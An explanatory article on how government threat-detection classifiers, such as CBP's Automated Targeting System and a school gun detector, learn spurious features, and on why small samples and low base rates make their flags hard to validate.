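# Spurious features in government threat-detection classifiers: how they are learned and why they are hard to audit

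## How governments build classifiers to find threats

A threat classifier is a statistical model that scores how likely a person, object or record is to be a threat. Border agencies, police forces and intelligence services use these models because they have far more to screen than their staff can examine. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) processes more than a million passengers and pedestrians a day, according to *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (2026), written testimony to Congress by Diane Sabatino, a senior CBP official. Law enforcement was the most common use of artificial intelligence in 2025 at CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

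These models learn from past cases, which include few attackers. A model can therefore come to rely on a trait that those attackers happened to share, such as a travel habit or a way of walking, but that has no stable link to the danger. Such a trait is called a spurious feature.

### From past cases to a flag

An imaginary customs office wants to know which parcels to open. It has records of 50,000 parcels that its officers have already opened, including each parcel's country of dispatch, its declared weight, the age of the sender's account and the hour the postage was paid. These attributes are the features. The office also recorded whether officers found contraband in each parcel. That record is the label, and the parcels that contained contraband are the known cases. Features can also be unnamed patterns. If the office gives its model X-ray images instead of a table, the model receives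 the brightness of each point in the image, and any pattern among those points can serve as a feature.

In a simple model, training consists of finding a weight for each feature. A program starts with arbitrary weights, computes a score for every parcel, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the contraband parcels score higher and the rest score lower. It repeats this many thousands of times. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* defines machine learning methods as "algorithms that improve their performance automatically through experience". Here, the experience is only the labelled parcels, and the program has no other information about smuggling. A pattern in those parcels will raise or lower the weights whether it comes from the habits of smugglers or of the officers who chose which parcels to open.

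A model can do very well on the parcels it trained on by memorising them, so developers hold some back for testing. The office might train the model on 40,000 parcels and test it on the remaining 10,000. A high score on this held-out set is good evidence that the model has found a pattern that holds across the whole collection. It is much weaker evidence about parcels outside the collection, because the held-out parcels passed through the same offices in the same years as the training parcels.

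The model gives each case a numerical score, but an officer needs a yes or a no, so the office picks a threshold and flags every case that scores above it. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the model flags, and the miss rate is the share of real threats that it fails to flag. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless cases, and raising it does the reverse, so changing the threshold cannot reduce both error rates.

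Neither rate measures how often a flag is right, which is what matters most to someone who has just been stopped. That measure is precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything screened. Where threats are very rare, a model with a false alarm rate of one per cent can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. CBP's figures give some idea of how rare a target can be. In the 2025 fiscal year, according to Sabatino, its officers used large scanners on more than 17 million containers, rail cars and vehicles and caught 66 hidden passengers, fewer than one for every 250,000 scans. The same scans led officers to 110,000 pounds of narcotics, so the base rate depends on the type of threat. These figures count only what officers found. Nobody knows how much got through, so an agency can only estimate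 its base rate and its miss rate.

A person then acts on the flag. DHS cites this step when it argues that many of its tools fall outside the stricter federal safeguards, which cover systems whose output is "a principal basis" for consequential decisions. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this argument a fallacy because an officer cannot unsee an output, so the system partly shapes the decision even when the officer believes the judgement is independent. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, likewise describes people's tendency to defer to automated outputs as well documented. Froude is an analyst at an advocacy group, and hers is an opinion piece. Her point seems weaker when an officer can check the flag directly, as by opening a parcel, than when an officer questions a traveller about what he may do next year, because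 the flag may then be most of the evidence the officer has.

### Records, movements and images

The systems that governments run fall roughly into three families, according to what goes into them.

Record scoring uses facts in files. For example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another DHS agency, used a "Hurricane Score" to rate noncitizens living in the community while their cases were pending. Scores ran from one to five, with higher numbers meaning a greater predicted likelihood of slipping away and evading detection. ICE began using the score in February 2019 and has now retired it, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

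Behaviour-reading systems use sensors such as cameras, microphones or radar to analyse how a person moves, speaks or acts. Gait systems, for example, analyse the way someone walks. The model learns its features from the recordings instead of using ones entered by hand. It can use anything in a recording that improves its results in training, which may include the floor, the lighting or the camera.

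Object recognition finds things in pictures, such as a weapon in an X-ray image or a person in scrubland. The surveillance towers that the company Anduril makes for the US border watch for people, vehicles and animals, assess whether an object is likely to be a person, and alert border agents. DHS maintains that the towers merely report the presence of an item. Froude replies that agents cannot scan the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Both descriptions can be true. A second person can check the label by looking at the same picture, whereas nobody can see an intention in a booking record. But this check only establishes whether a person is there, and the picture may contain nothing that shows whether that person is a threat.

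Two older techniques do part of the same job without learning from data. One is watchlist matching, which compares a traveller's identity with a list of names. It checks only whether the traveller is someone on the list. The main American list, the Terrorist Screening Database, listed about 1.2 million people in June 2017, according to *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction* (Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez, 2023), a report for the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute. A match can be wrong because it identifies the wrong person or because the person never belonged on the list. A 2007 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found errors or inconsistencies in nearly 40 per cent of the records it examined.

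A handwritten rule reaches further because it can pick out people the government has never heard of. An official writes down a condition, such as a one-way ticket bought in cash for a certain route, and a computer finds every booking that meets it. A rule resembles a classifier in this respect, and it can just as easily rest on a coincidence. But unlike the weights in a trained model, a rule was written by someone who had a reason for it, and a supervisor can ask that person what the reason was.

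Agencies combine all of these methods. In the cargo procedure that Sabatino described, CBP uses shipping data and intelligence to pick out high-risk shipments, then scans them with X-ray or gamma-ray machines. At newer drive-through scanners, officers in remote command centres read the images as vehicles pass. CBP also plans to use AI to reduce this manual work, with money from a fund of more than $1 billion. Record scoring would then influence which shipments CBP scans, and object recognition would influence which images an officer studies closely.

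### The Automated Targeting System

CBP's Automated Targeting System (ATS) picks out those shipments, and it is also the best-documented American example of screening people from their records. It began as a tool for cargo. Its use on travellers became widely known only in November 2006, when the Department of Homeland Security published a legally required notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2006). Newspapers covered it within weeks. The Daily Herald's *Air travelers being rated for safety risks* reported that federal agents had for four years been giving millions of international travellers, including Americans, computer-generated risk scores. According to the article, the inputs included how people paid for their tickets, their past one-way trips, their seating preference and the kind of meal they ordered. Travellers could not see the assessments or challenge them directly,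 and the government planned to keep them for up to forty years.

The notice supports most of this. It lists 39 items that an airline's booking record may hold, including seat information, forms of payment, one-way tickets, number of bags, travel agent and history of missed flights. Meals are not listed by name, but airlines ordinarily use one of the listed fields, "Special Services Request", for special meals, so the newspaper's claim about what the system could hold is plausible. This matters because a halal or kosher meal is a proxy for religion, which the record need not mention. But the list shows only what data was available. Neither the notice nor the news report establishes that any rule ever used a meal or a seat, or that such a rule would have caught anyone.

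The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) states that only cargo and conveyances receive a score, and that travellers "are not assigned scores". The department's 2006 notice had referred more loosely to a "level of risk" for each item and person. For cargo, the system applies weighted rules to the manifest, the importer's security filing and the entry data, then adds up the results. In some places, a shipment that scores above a set threshold is held automatically. For travellers, the system checks whether a person's information fits a targeting rule, and officers review each match. The difference between a match and a score is real but small. A match is an output with two values and, much like a score with a threshold, it determines which travellers officers review.

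The rules come from officers' experience, analysis of trends in suspicious activity, law enforcement cases and raw intelligence. Because the public documents describe the process only in outline, Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez reconstruct how a rule might be written. In their example, CBP receives intelligence that people who have spent time in a particular region are more likely to commit a terrorist act. It could then write a rule that flags signs of travel there in arrival records, visa applications or notes of earlier interrogations.

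ATS can apply such rules to a large amount of data. Besides bookings, it holds copies of border-crossing records, visa applications and refusals, student visa files, arrest records and the terrorist watchlist. It can also query Interpol, a register of stolen vehicles and commercial data brokers. The department has added addenda to the 2017 assessment on facial recognition, information from travellers' electronic devices, bank reports and commercial licence plate readers.

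When ATS flags a traveller, an analyst consults further records and may tell officers at the port of entry to question the traveller or search his luggage. Just Security's *DHS Must Evaluate and Overhaul its Flawed Automated Systems* explains that officers may also search a phone or laptop and keep the data in ATS, where it can inform later vetting. CBP's Analytical Framework for Intelligence also took in ATS assessments and did its own predictive modelling, according to *Automated Targeting System*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that sued for the records in 2014.

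### Where machine learning enters

Rules that officers write are not machine learning, and the Department of Homeland Security still called ATS a "rule-managed technology" in one of its later notices. It is harder to establish how far that description holds today. Sabatino testified in 2026 that ATS is used to choose high-risk shipments, but did not say how it ranks them. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *CBP intelligence platform sits at intersection of border enforcement and domestic surveillance* described a newer platform built directly on ATS, in which analysts write intelligence reports and can compare a photograph with the system's holdings. CBP states that this platform does no predictive analytics or risk scoring itself. Face comparison generally relies on trained models, but, like a watchlist check, it identifies a person without assessing whether he is dangerous.

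The evidence that CBP uses predictive models comes mainly from officials' remarks. CBP's technology chief said in GovCIO Media & Research's *CBP Considers Generative AI in Border Security Systems* that the agency has developed models for predictive analytics since the mid-2000s. Sabatino, interviewed for the podcast *Securing the Border: Technology Innovation and the Operational Edge, Part 1*, spoke of using machine learning "in our targeting models". CDO Magazine reported that Adina Pantella, who directs CBP's passenger systems, told a conference that the agency was building machine learning into screening and vetting to pick out suspicious patterns before travellers arrive. CBP also uses historical data in ATS for what it calls predictive threat modelling, but Just Security found almost no published information about how that process works or what the resulting models look like. It is reasonable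 to conclude that CBP's targeting uses trained models, but in these remarks officials did not specify which flags come from them or what features and labels they use.

DHS offers foreign governments free traveller-screening software, the Global Travel Assessment System, which originally combined a rule engine with watchlist matching. In 2018 The Intercept reported that the department had hired DataRobot to add predictive models. The models had to return a result in under a second and be able to work from ticket records and demographics alone, such as origin airport, name, birthday, gender and citizenship. They could also use the seat number, travel agent and credit card information. One use described in the contract documents was to predict whether a passenger meant to join a terrorist group abroad, by comparing such details "with known instances". The Intercept found no requirement that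 the software be able to show how it produced a result.

Suppose a model of this kind gives a passenger a high score. If a handwritten rule had flagged him, an official could look up the rule and dispute its reasoning, because ATS records which rules produced each assessment. The trained model gives only a number. That number may depend on something that people who join armed groups really do, or on a booking detail that a handful of known cases shared by chance. If the held-out cases share that detail too, the model will pass its test either way. The officer, the developer, a court or the passenger would need another way to find out which it was.

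## What makes a feature spurious, and why training picks it up

Suppose a police force wants a model that can tell from video whether a person is carrying a hidden weapon. It collects 200 clips, half of them showing threats. All 100 threat clips come from site A, a border crossing where officers made the arrests. Of the 100 harmless clips, 10 come from site A and 90 from site B, a railway station that could supply ordinary footage cheaply. Every frame from site A shows a grey floor filmed from a high camera. A genuine cue, such as a jacket that hangs as if weighed down by a weapon, appears in 90 of the threat clips and 10 of the harmless ones.

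The rule "site A means threat" is right about all 100 threats and 90 of the harmless clips, so it scores 95 per cent. A rule that relies on the jacket is right about 90 of each and scores 90 per cent. Each rule's score is about the same on held-out clips, which have the same mix of sites. The force then installs the model at a new checkpoint, which also has a grey floor and a high camera. The footage looks like site A's, so the site rule flags everyone who walks through. The jacket rule, despite its lower score, would have flagged one harmless person in ten.

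A model with access to both cues would gain nothing by combining them here. If the jacket cue is equally reliable at both sites, the site A clips show 90 threats with the cue, 10 threats without it, 1 harmless person with it and 9 without it. A rule that requires both site A and the cue misses 10 threats and raises 1 false alarm. Among the people at site A who lack the cue, threats outnumber harmless people by 10 to 9, so the best-scoring rule flags them too and does not use the jacket.

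| Rule | Correct clips out of 200 | Harmless people flagged at the new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Site A means threat | 190 | All |
| Site A and the jacket cue together mean threat | 189 | 1 in 10 |
| The jacket cue means threat | 180 | 1 in 10 |

A single clip separates the rule that is useless at the new checkpoint from one that still carries some information there.

### The definition

The look of site A is a spurious feature. Of the 110 training clips from site A, 100 (91 per cent) are labelled as threats, compared with 50 per cent of all training clips. At the new checkpoint, the feature does not distinguish one person from another. In general, a feature is spurious if its association with the label in the training data, P(label given feature), does not hold where the system is used. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and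 colleagues, 2025) defines a spurious feature in much the same way, as one that predicts the label in the training set but need not do so in the test set.

Taken literally, the formula labels too many features spurious. P(label given feature) changes for every feature when the base rate changes, and training sets nearly always contain a far higher share of threats than the real world does. If one person in 10,000 at the checkpoint carries a weapon, P(threat given jacket cue) falls from 90 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. This is a serious problem for precision, but it does not make the cue spurious, because someone who shows it is still about nine times as likely as the average person to be carrying a weapon.

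The ratio of a feature's frequency among threats to its frequency among harmless people has to be the same at the checkpoint as in training. For the jacket cue, it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in both. For the look of site A, it is 1 / 0.1 = 10 in training but 1 / 1 = 1 at the checkpoint, which means the feature carries no information there.

This definition does not mention causes. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) say that spurious correlations come from artefacts that are unrelated to the security problem but still separate the classes. The two definitions usually cover the same features. A grey floor, for example, has nothing to do with weapons, so nobody should expect it to keep predicting them. But a feature can meet one definition and not the other, as the harder cases below show.

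Spurious features are easy to confuse with proxies, confounds and irrelevant attributes. A proxy, such as a special meal that stands in for religion, may predict reliably, so not every proxy is spurious. A confound is a circumstance that makes the threat examples differ from the harmless ones for reasons unrelated to the threat. In the example, the confound is the force's decision to film the two groups mostly in different places. The model's input includes the grey floor that results from that decision, but not the decision itself. An irrelevant attribute, such as the last digit of a booking number, has no association with the label even in training, so it doesn't help the model unless a handful of known cases happen to share the same digit.

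Finally, the law may forbid an agency to use a feature that predicts well. Better data will not answer this objection, because it is legal rather than statistical. Critics and defenders of these systems can easily end up arguing about different questions, since proof that a feature predicts is a good reply to the charge that it is spurious but may not address whether using it is lawful.

### A heavy load and a nationality

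Suppose that a heavy load under a coat shortens the wearer's steps, and that a model learns to flag short steps. The feature looks sound on a causal reading because the link is physical, but the link is to a load, not to a threat. If 90 per cent of the attackers in the training clips walk this way and 10 per cent of the harmless people do, short steps are 9 times as common among attackers. In a station before a public holiday, when perhaps 60 per cent of harmless travellers are carrying something heavy, that ratio falls to 1.5. The feature loses most of its value there, even though loads still shorten steps. Short steps seem to be a genuine cue to a load everywhere, but a cue to a threat only where few harmless people carry loads. Spuriousness is therefore a matter of degree and depends on where the system operates.

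Nationality raises a different difficulty. Suppose that for three years every known member of a violent network comes from one country. The association holds in the training data, in the held-out data and at the airport. By the definition, nationality is not spurious during those years, although nearly everyone of that nationality is harmless and a flag based on it would almost always be wrong. Then the network starts to recruit elsewhere, and the association fades or reverses. Nothing in the three years of data distinguishes nationality from a feature whose association will last. The only reason to doubt it is causal, since nationality does not make anyone violent and a group can change where it recruits.

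It seems better to call a feature spurious only relative to a stated place and period. If a feature that later fails counted as spurious all along, nobody could test the definition, since any association might fail some day. Arp and colleagues similarly note that a correlation may be spurious in one setting and a valid signal in another, and they advise developers to state the system's objective in advance. Training data alone can therefore never show that a feature is sound, because soundness is a claim about data from somewhere else.

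### A false alarm in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, sent an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of crisps while waiting outside with friends after football practice. The system, made by Omnilert, examines images from existing school cameras for objects that resemble firearms. It estimates the likelihood of a threat and passes on whatever reaches a set threshold, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026).

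According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. The principal still reported it to a school police officer at 7:17, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. The principal had not noticed the cancellation, The Baltimore Banner reported, citing an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. Police drew their guns on Allen. He and three other teenagers sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026, and their complaint says that officers also handcuffed and searched them. They are seeking a court order that would bar such systems until the county has proper procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee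 for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them.

Accounts conflict on why the classifier raised the alert. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun, but declined to share the picture. Allen, who said police had shown it to him, disagreed: "It looked like a bag of chips." The inspector general concluded that the student's hand, rather than the bag, had triggered the alert. In that account, the system responded to the hand's movement, position and angle as he held an object near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

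If the company is right, the model responded to a shape that guns really have. That shape is a genuine cue, and the alert was the kind of error that any threshold allows. The inspector general's explanation gives more reason to suspect a spurious feature. People do hold guns near the hip, but they also hold phones and snacks there. If the training pictures showed many hands with guns and few with anything else, the model could have learned the pose instead of the gun. The pose would be a spurious feature because it would be a far less reliable sign of a gun in a schoolyard full of teenagers eating than in the training pictures. Neither explanation came with an account of those pictures or of how often the system flags other objects held the same way, and a single alert is equally consistent with both.

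If the system flagged harmless objects held at that angle far more often than the same objects lying on a bench, that would be evidence that it relies on how an object is held. A large number of false alarms would not be enough. The system has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent of them required staff to notify the police, but guns are so rare in schools that a detector relying only on the shape of a gun could have a similar record.

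Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether race had played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender and concentrates on a moving object. This reasoning is weak because an image classifier can use skin tone in the picture even if race is not a separate input. The school system's statement that alerts "are based on objects, not individuals" has the same weakness, since it describes only what the product is meant to find. The published evidence leaves open whether race affected this alert.

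### Why training prefers such rules

In the two-site clips, the model learns the spurious feature because the floor predicts the label better than the jacket does. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. One of their examples is a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information the photograph did not show, so the best-scoring model had to use it. But the model was meant to help before the doctor had decided, when there would be no ink.

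Collecting more data in the same proportions does not fix this, because the site rule would still score 95 per cent on a million clips. The mix of sites has to change. If 50 of the 100 harmless clips had come from site A, the site rule would have scored only 75 per cent, which is lower than the jacket rule's score.

A classifier can also learn a spurious feature when a genuine one would work just as well on the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could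 have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the category.

Their paper also describes a real case like the two-site example. A model detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, so the hospital predicted the diagnosis fairly well.

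Geirhos and colleagues compare networks' tendency to learn position instead of shape with a "principle of least effort" in human language, and attribute it to two features of training. The usual measure of error encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual procedure for adjusting weights favours simple functions to begin with. The clips illustrate the first of these. Each adjustment to the weights is roughly proportional to the remaining error. A grey floor is available in every frame from the start, whereas the drag of a jacket emerges only from comparing many points over several frames. By the time the network could begin to represent the jacket, learning the floor has removed most of the errors, so little is left to increase the jacket's weights. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) likewise describes networks as learning easier features in place of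 those that make up the object, as long as the easier ones classify correctly.

This explanation becomes circular if a cue is called easy merely because a network learned it. Ease also depends on the model's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, could not have used position in the star and moon task. Geirhos and colleagues attribute ease to the combination of architecture, training data, error measure and optimisation procedure. They are probably right, but this means that a developer cannot predict from a list of attributes which one the network will rely on.

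Average accuracy can hide the result. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on smaller and smaller random samples of a standard collection of bird photographs, in which 95 per cent of waterbirds appear against water and 95 per cent of landbirds against land. Average accuracy stayed high even for very small samples, but accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell substantially. In the two-site clips, the group with the lowest accuracy is the ten harmless people filmed at site A. The site rule misclassifies all ten, which lowers its average accuracy by only five percentage points.

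### When equal scores conceal different features

In another version of the example, the jacket cue fits every clip and all the harmless clips come from site B. The site rule, the jacket rule and any number of mixtures of the two now score 100 per cent, so the data give no reason to prefer one. The training program still returns a single model, and its choice can depend on chance details such as the random initial weights. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from structural failure by what happens on retraining. If the spurious feature scores best, every retrained copy should show the same defect, whereas copies from an underspecified process can behave differently from one another.

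To test this, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, identical except for the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. Pixelation is an artificial test, and on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings the spread was only about twice that on ordinary images.

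These results show that the copies behaved differently, which is only indirect evidence that they used different features. An experiment with language models gives more direct evidence. Researchers produced 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are, and each version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. They then had each version compare sentences about a profession with the same sentences about "a man" or "a woman". The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in the profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Versions that performed almost equally well on the main test therefore differed greatly in how much they relied on gender.

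Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks and image data. The same paper examines simple weighted sums of genetic variants that predict pressure inside the eye. Many variants almost always occur together, so a developer can choose any one from each cluster with little effect on the score. The researchers built 1,000 such models from different choices, using data from mostly British participants. All performed about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British ones, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Booking records seem likely to contain similar clusters, since a route, a travel agent and a form of payment may often go together. If so, a record-scoring model could rely on any of them and get much the same test result, and an agency that retrained the model could not assume that the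 new version relied on the same ones.

### Evidence from computer security

Governments seldom release the data behind models that screen people. Computer security researchers, by contrast, can often obtain the training data, look for confounds and remove them. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers published over ten years at leading security conferences, looking for common machine-learning mistakes. They judged spurious correlations to be present in 20 per cent of the papers, but could not always tell when a paper had not tried to explain its model's decisions.

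They then measured the damage in cases of their own. One concerned malicious Android apps, where a researcher who collects examples in the obvious way will unintentionally draw the two classes largely from different places, as in the two-site clips. In a large public archive, about 80 per cent of all apps come from the official Google Play store, while about 70 per cent of apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese app markets.

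The researchers combined 10,000 harmless Google Play apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, and, for comparison, combined the same harmless apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play. They trained two existing types of detector on each collection. When all the apps came from Google Play, the share of malicious apps missed rose from 3.6 to 15.4 per cent for one detector and from 11.7 to 26.6 per cent for the other. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent and from 97.2 to 94.8 per cent. In the mixed collection, the web address of the Google Play store was among the five strongest signs that an app was harmless, which is difficult to explain unless the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. Some of the extra misses may have another cause, since malware that got past Google's own checks could be harder to spot.

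A second experiment, on models that identify who wrote a piece of code from its style, isolates the reliance more cleanly. Researchers had tested these models on entries to a programming contest, where contestants in a hurry paste the same personal template into every entry, including parts they never use. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48 per cent. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy recovered to within 6 or 7 per cent of the original. The original training data had therefore contained a usable signal of style, but the models had relied on the template because it was available.

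Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for spurious features in 19 public datasets of encrypted internet traffic. Encryption hides the content of a message, so a classifier must identify malware or the app in use from what remains visible, such as addresses, timing and packet sizes. The researchers ranked the visible fields by how strongly each depended on the label. Network addresses and port numbers came near the top for every task. These identify the particular machines in a recording, and may reflect how the laboratory was set up more than the presence of malware.

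The team then hid or scrambled suspect fields in six of the datasets and measured the effect on NetMamba, a large pre-trained network, and a simple decision tree. Hiding addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of both models on all six. NetMamba's largest such fall on a dataset of virtual private network traffic, from 88.5 to 78.2 per cent, came from scrambling them. The paper reports equally consistent drops from removing the name of the server that a user contacts, but its own figures show that this raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets. Some of these changes are small enough to be noise, as each test set contained only a tenth of the sampled traffic.

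On another of the datasets, traffic from 30 apps, NetMamba and the decision tree were both about 96 per cent accurate but relied on different features. Scrambling the counters that number the data in a connection cut NetMamba's accuracy to 85.3 per cent but left the tree's at 95.5. A developer who had examined only the tree would have thought those counters nearly harmless.

The researchers also tested whether some features stay stable when the setting changes, by comparing traffic from the same apps on a fast, steady connection and on a slow one that lost packets. The field that gives how much data a computer is ready to receive had very different distributions on the two connections, with a divergence of 2.36, where zero means identical. The divergence for packet length was 0.06. A model that recognises an app by the first field would probably become less accurate when the network slows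 down, but one that uses packet length probably would not.

Even so, Wang and colleagues do not recommend that developers always remove the suspect fields. In a factory network where every machine keeps a fixed address, the address may be a good feature as long as nobody moves the machines.

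## Learning and testing with very few known cases

The police force in the two-site example had 100 clips of threats to learn from. A government looking for terrorists may have seven known cases. Even if it collects them without any confound, the seven people will share some traits by chance.

### Coincidences

Suppose 30 per cent of people have some harmless trait, such as a particular make of phone. If the trait has nothing to do with the threat, each known case has it with probability 0.3, and all seven have it with probability 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 4,600. More generally, such a trait, found in a fraction q of people, appears in all n unrelated known cases with probability qⁿ.

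A trait that occurs in 30 per cent of people has about one chance in 4,600 of fitting all seven known cases by coincidence. But a developer with travel, call and payment records can derive a huge number of traits from them, such as a night spent in a certain town or a call made on a certain weekday. Among 100,000 independent traits this common, about 100,000 × 0.3⁷ = 22 will fit all seven cases.

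Each of these traits is a poor detector on its own, since it would flag 30 per cent of harmless people. A rule that requires ten of them at once looks excellent, because it catches all seven known cases and flags only about 6 harmless people in a million. But an eighth member of the group, whom nobody has caught yet, is no more likely to meet it than a harmless person is.

With 70 known cases, the expected number of perfect fits among the 100,000 traits is about 10⁻³², effectively zero. Adding cases therefore solves this problem, but it does not remove a confound such as the one in the two-site clips.

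The formula also assumes that the known cases are independent of one another. Seven members of one cell may share a home town and a travel agent because they know each other, so many more than 22 traits could fit all seven. Some of those traits would keep predicting membership in that cell for as long as it existed but would be useless for detecting the next one.

Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) argue in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* that every feature an agency adds to its data raises the chance of a meaningless correlation, such as a link between terrorism and shoe size. They also point out that a model with more features needs more known cases to learn from, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Agencies have reason to combine datasets, because clues to an attack may be scattered across several of them, but the added features make the few known cases less adequate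 for training.

They also point to class imbalance: the data contain vastly more harmless people than terrorists. A model trained on seven terrorists and 100,000 other people could label everyone harmless and be right 99.99 per cent of the time. A developer can discard most of the harmless people to balance the data, but the model then learns from a much narrower range of harmless people. Imbalance seems a smaller problem than the shortage of known cases, however, because a collection of 7,000 terrorists and 100 million others would be just as unbalanced but contain far fewer coincidences. A developer can also give each known case more weight in training, but this adds no new cases.

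Verhelst and colleagues doubt that agencies can simply find more cases. Attackers, especially those who act alone, differ widely in motive, planning and execution. Seventy cases will expose a coincidence, but if the attackers have little in common, the model may have no genuine feature to learn instead.

### A perfect score on seven cases

The usual safeguard is to test on held-out cases. With only seven cases, a developer can train on six, score the seventh, and repeat until each case has been held out once. This works well against pure coincidence. About 73 of the 100,000 traits will fit any given six cases by chance, but the seventh person will have only about 30 per cent of those, like anyone else, so will not stand out. The protection disappears if the developer chose the features after looking at all seven cases, because that choice already used information about the person held out.

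Even a properly run test of this kind is imprecise. Suppose the model finds all seven threats. A model that detects a share p of such threats finds all seven with probability p⁷, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.65. A model that misses 35 per cent of threats would therefore still get a perfect score one time in twenty, so the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the detection rate is 65 per cent. Finding seventy out of seventy would raise the bound to 96 per cent, and establishing a detection rate of 99 per cent at the same confidence level takes about 300 cases without a miss.

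These bounds are optimistic for a threat classifier because they treat the test cases as a random sample of the threats the model will be used to detect. But an agency can only test on people it has already identified. Members who avoided notice may well behave differently, and seven known cases contain no information about them.

### The precision of a flag

Harmless people are easy to find, so an agency can measure its false alarm rate accurately. Precision is another matter when the base rate is low. Suppose a programme screens 50 million air passengers a year, of whom 50 are real threats, and its classifier detects 90 per cent of threats with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the precision, where d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate:

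precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b)) = (0.9 × 0.000001) / (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0009

The classifier flags 45 threats and about 50,000 harmless passengers, so about one flag in 1,100 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. Catching all 50 threats would barely help, because about 999 in 1,000 flags would still be wrong.

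The European Union requires its members to screen passengers' booking records. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would produce 500,000 false positives a year across the EU. The real accuracy is secret by law. The paper also notes that removing bias from the system would not change this result. Removing spurious features would not change it either, because a classifier that relies only on genuine cues can still have low precision when threats are this rare.

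Some counts from real programmes exist, but they need careful reading. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that airlines sent Austria's system 7,633,867 records in its first months in 2019, which produced about 490 hits a day for staff to verify. Over ten weeks that would be some 34,000 hits, of which staff confirmed 51. The German figures for 2024 look much better, but they count matches against lists rather than predictions about unknown passengers. The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* reports that comparison with police databases gave 207,409 hits among about 153 million passengers, and that officials passed on some 90,000 after review.

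*Data Mining for Terrorists* (Schneier, 2006) compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack and argues that people should investigate plots and direct the computers, instead of letting computers decide whom to investigate. Bayes' rule supports this argument. Suppose an investigation has narrowed the search to 500 associates of a known plotter, five of whom are involved. The classifier from the passenger example would flag four or five of the plotters and an average of 0.5 harmless people. With no change to the model, its precision would rise from 0.09 per cent to about 90 per cent.

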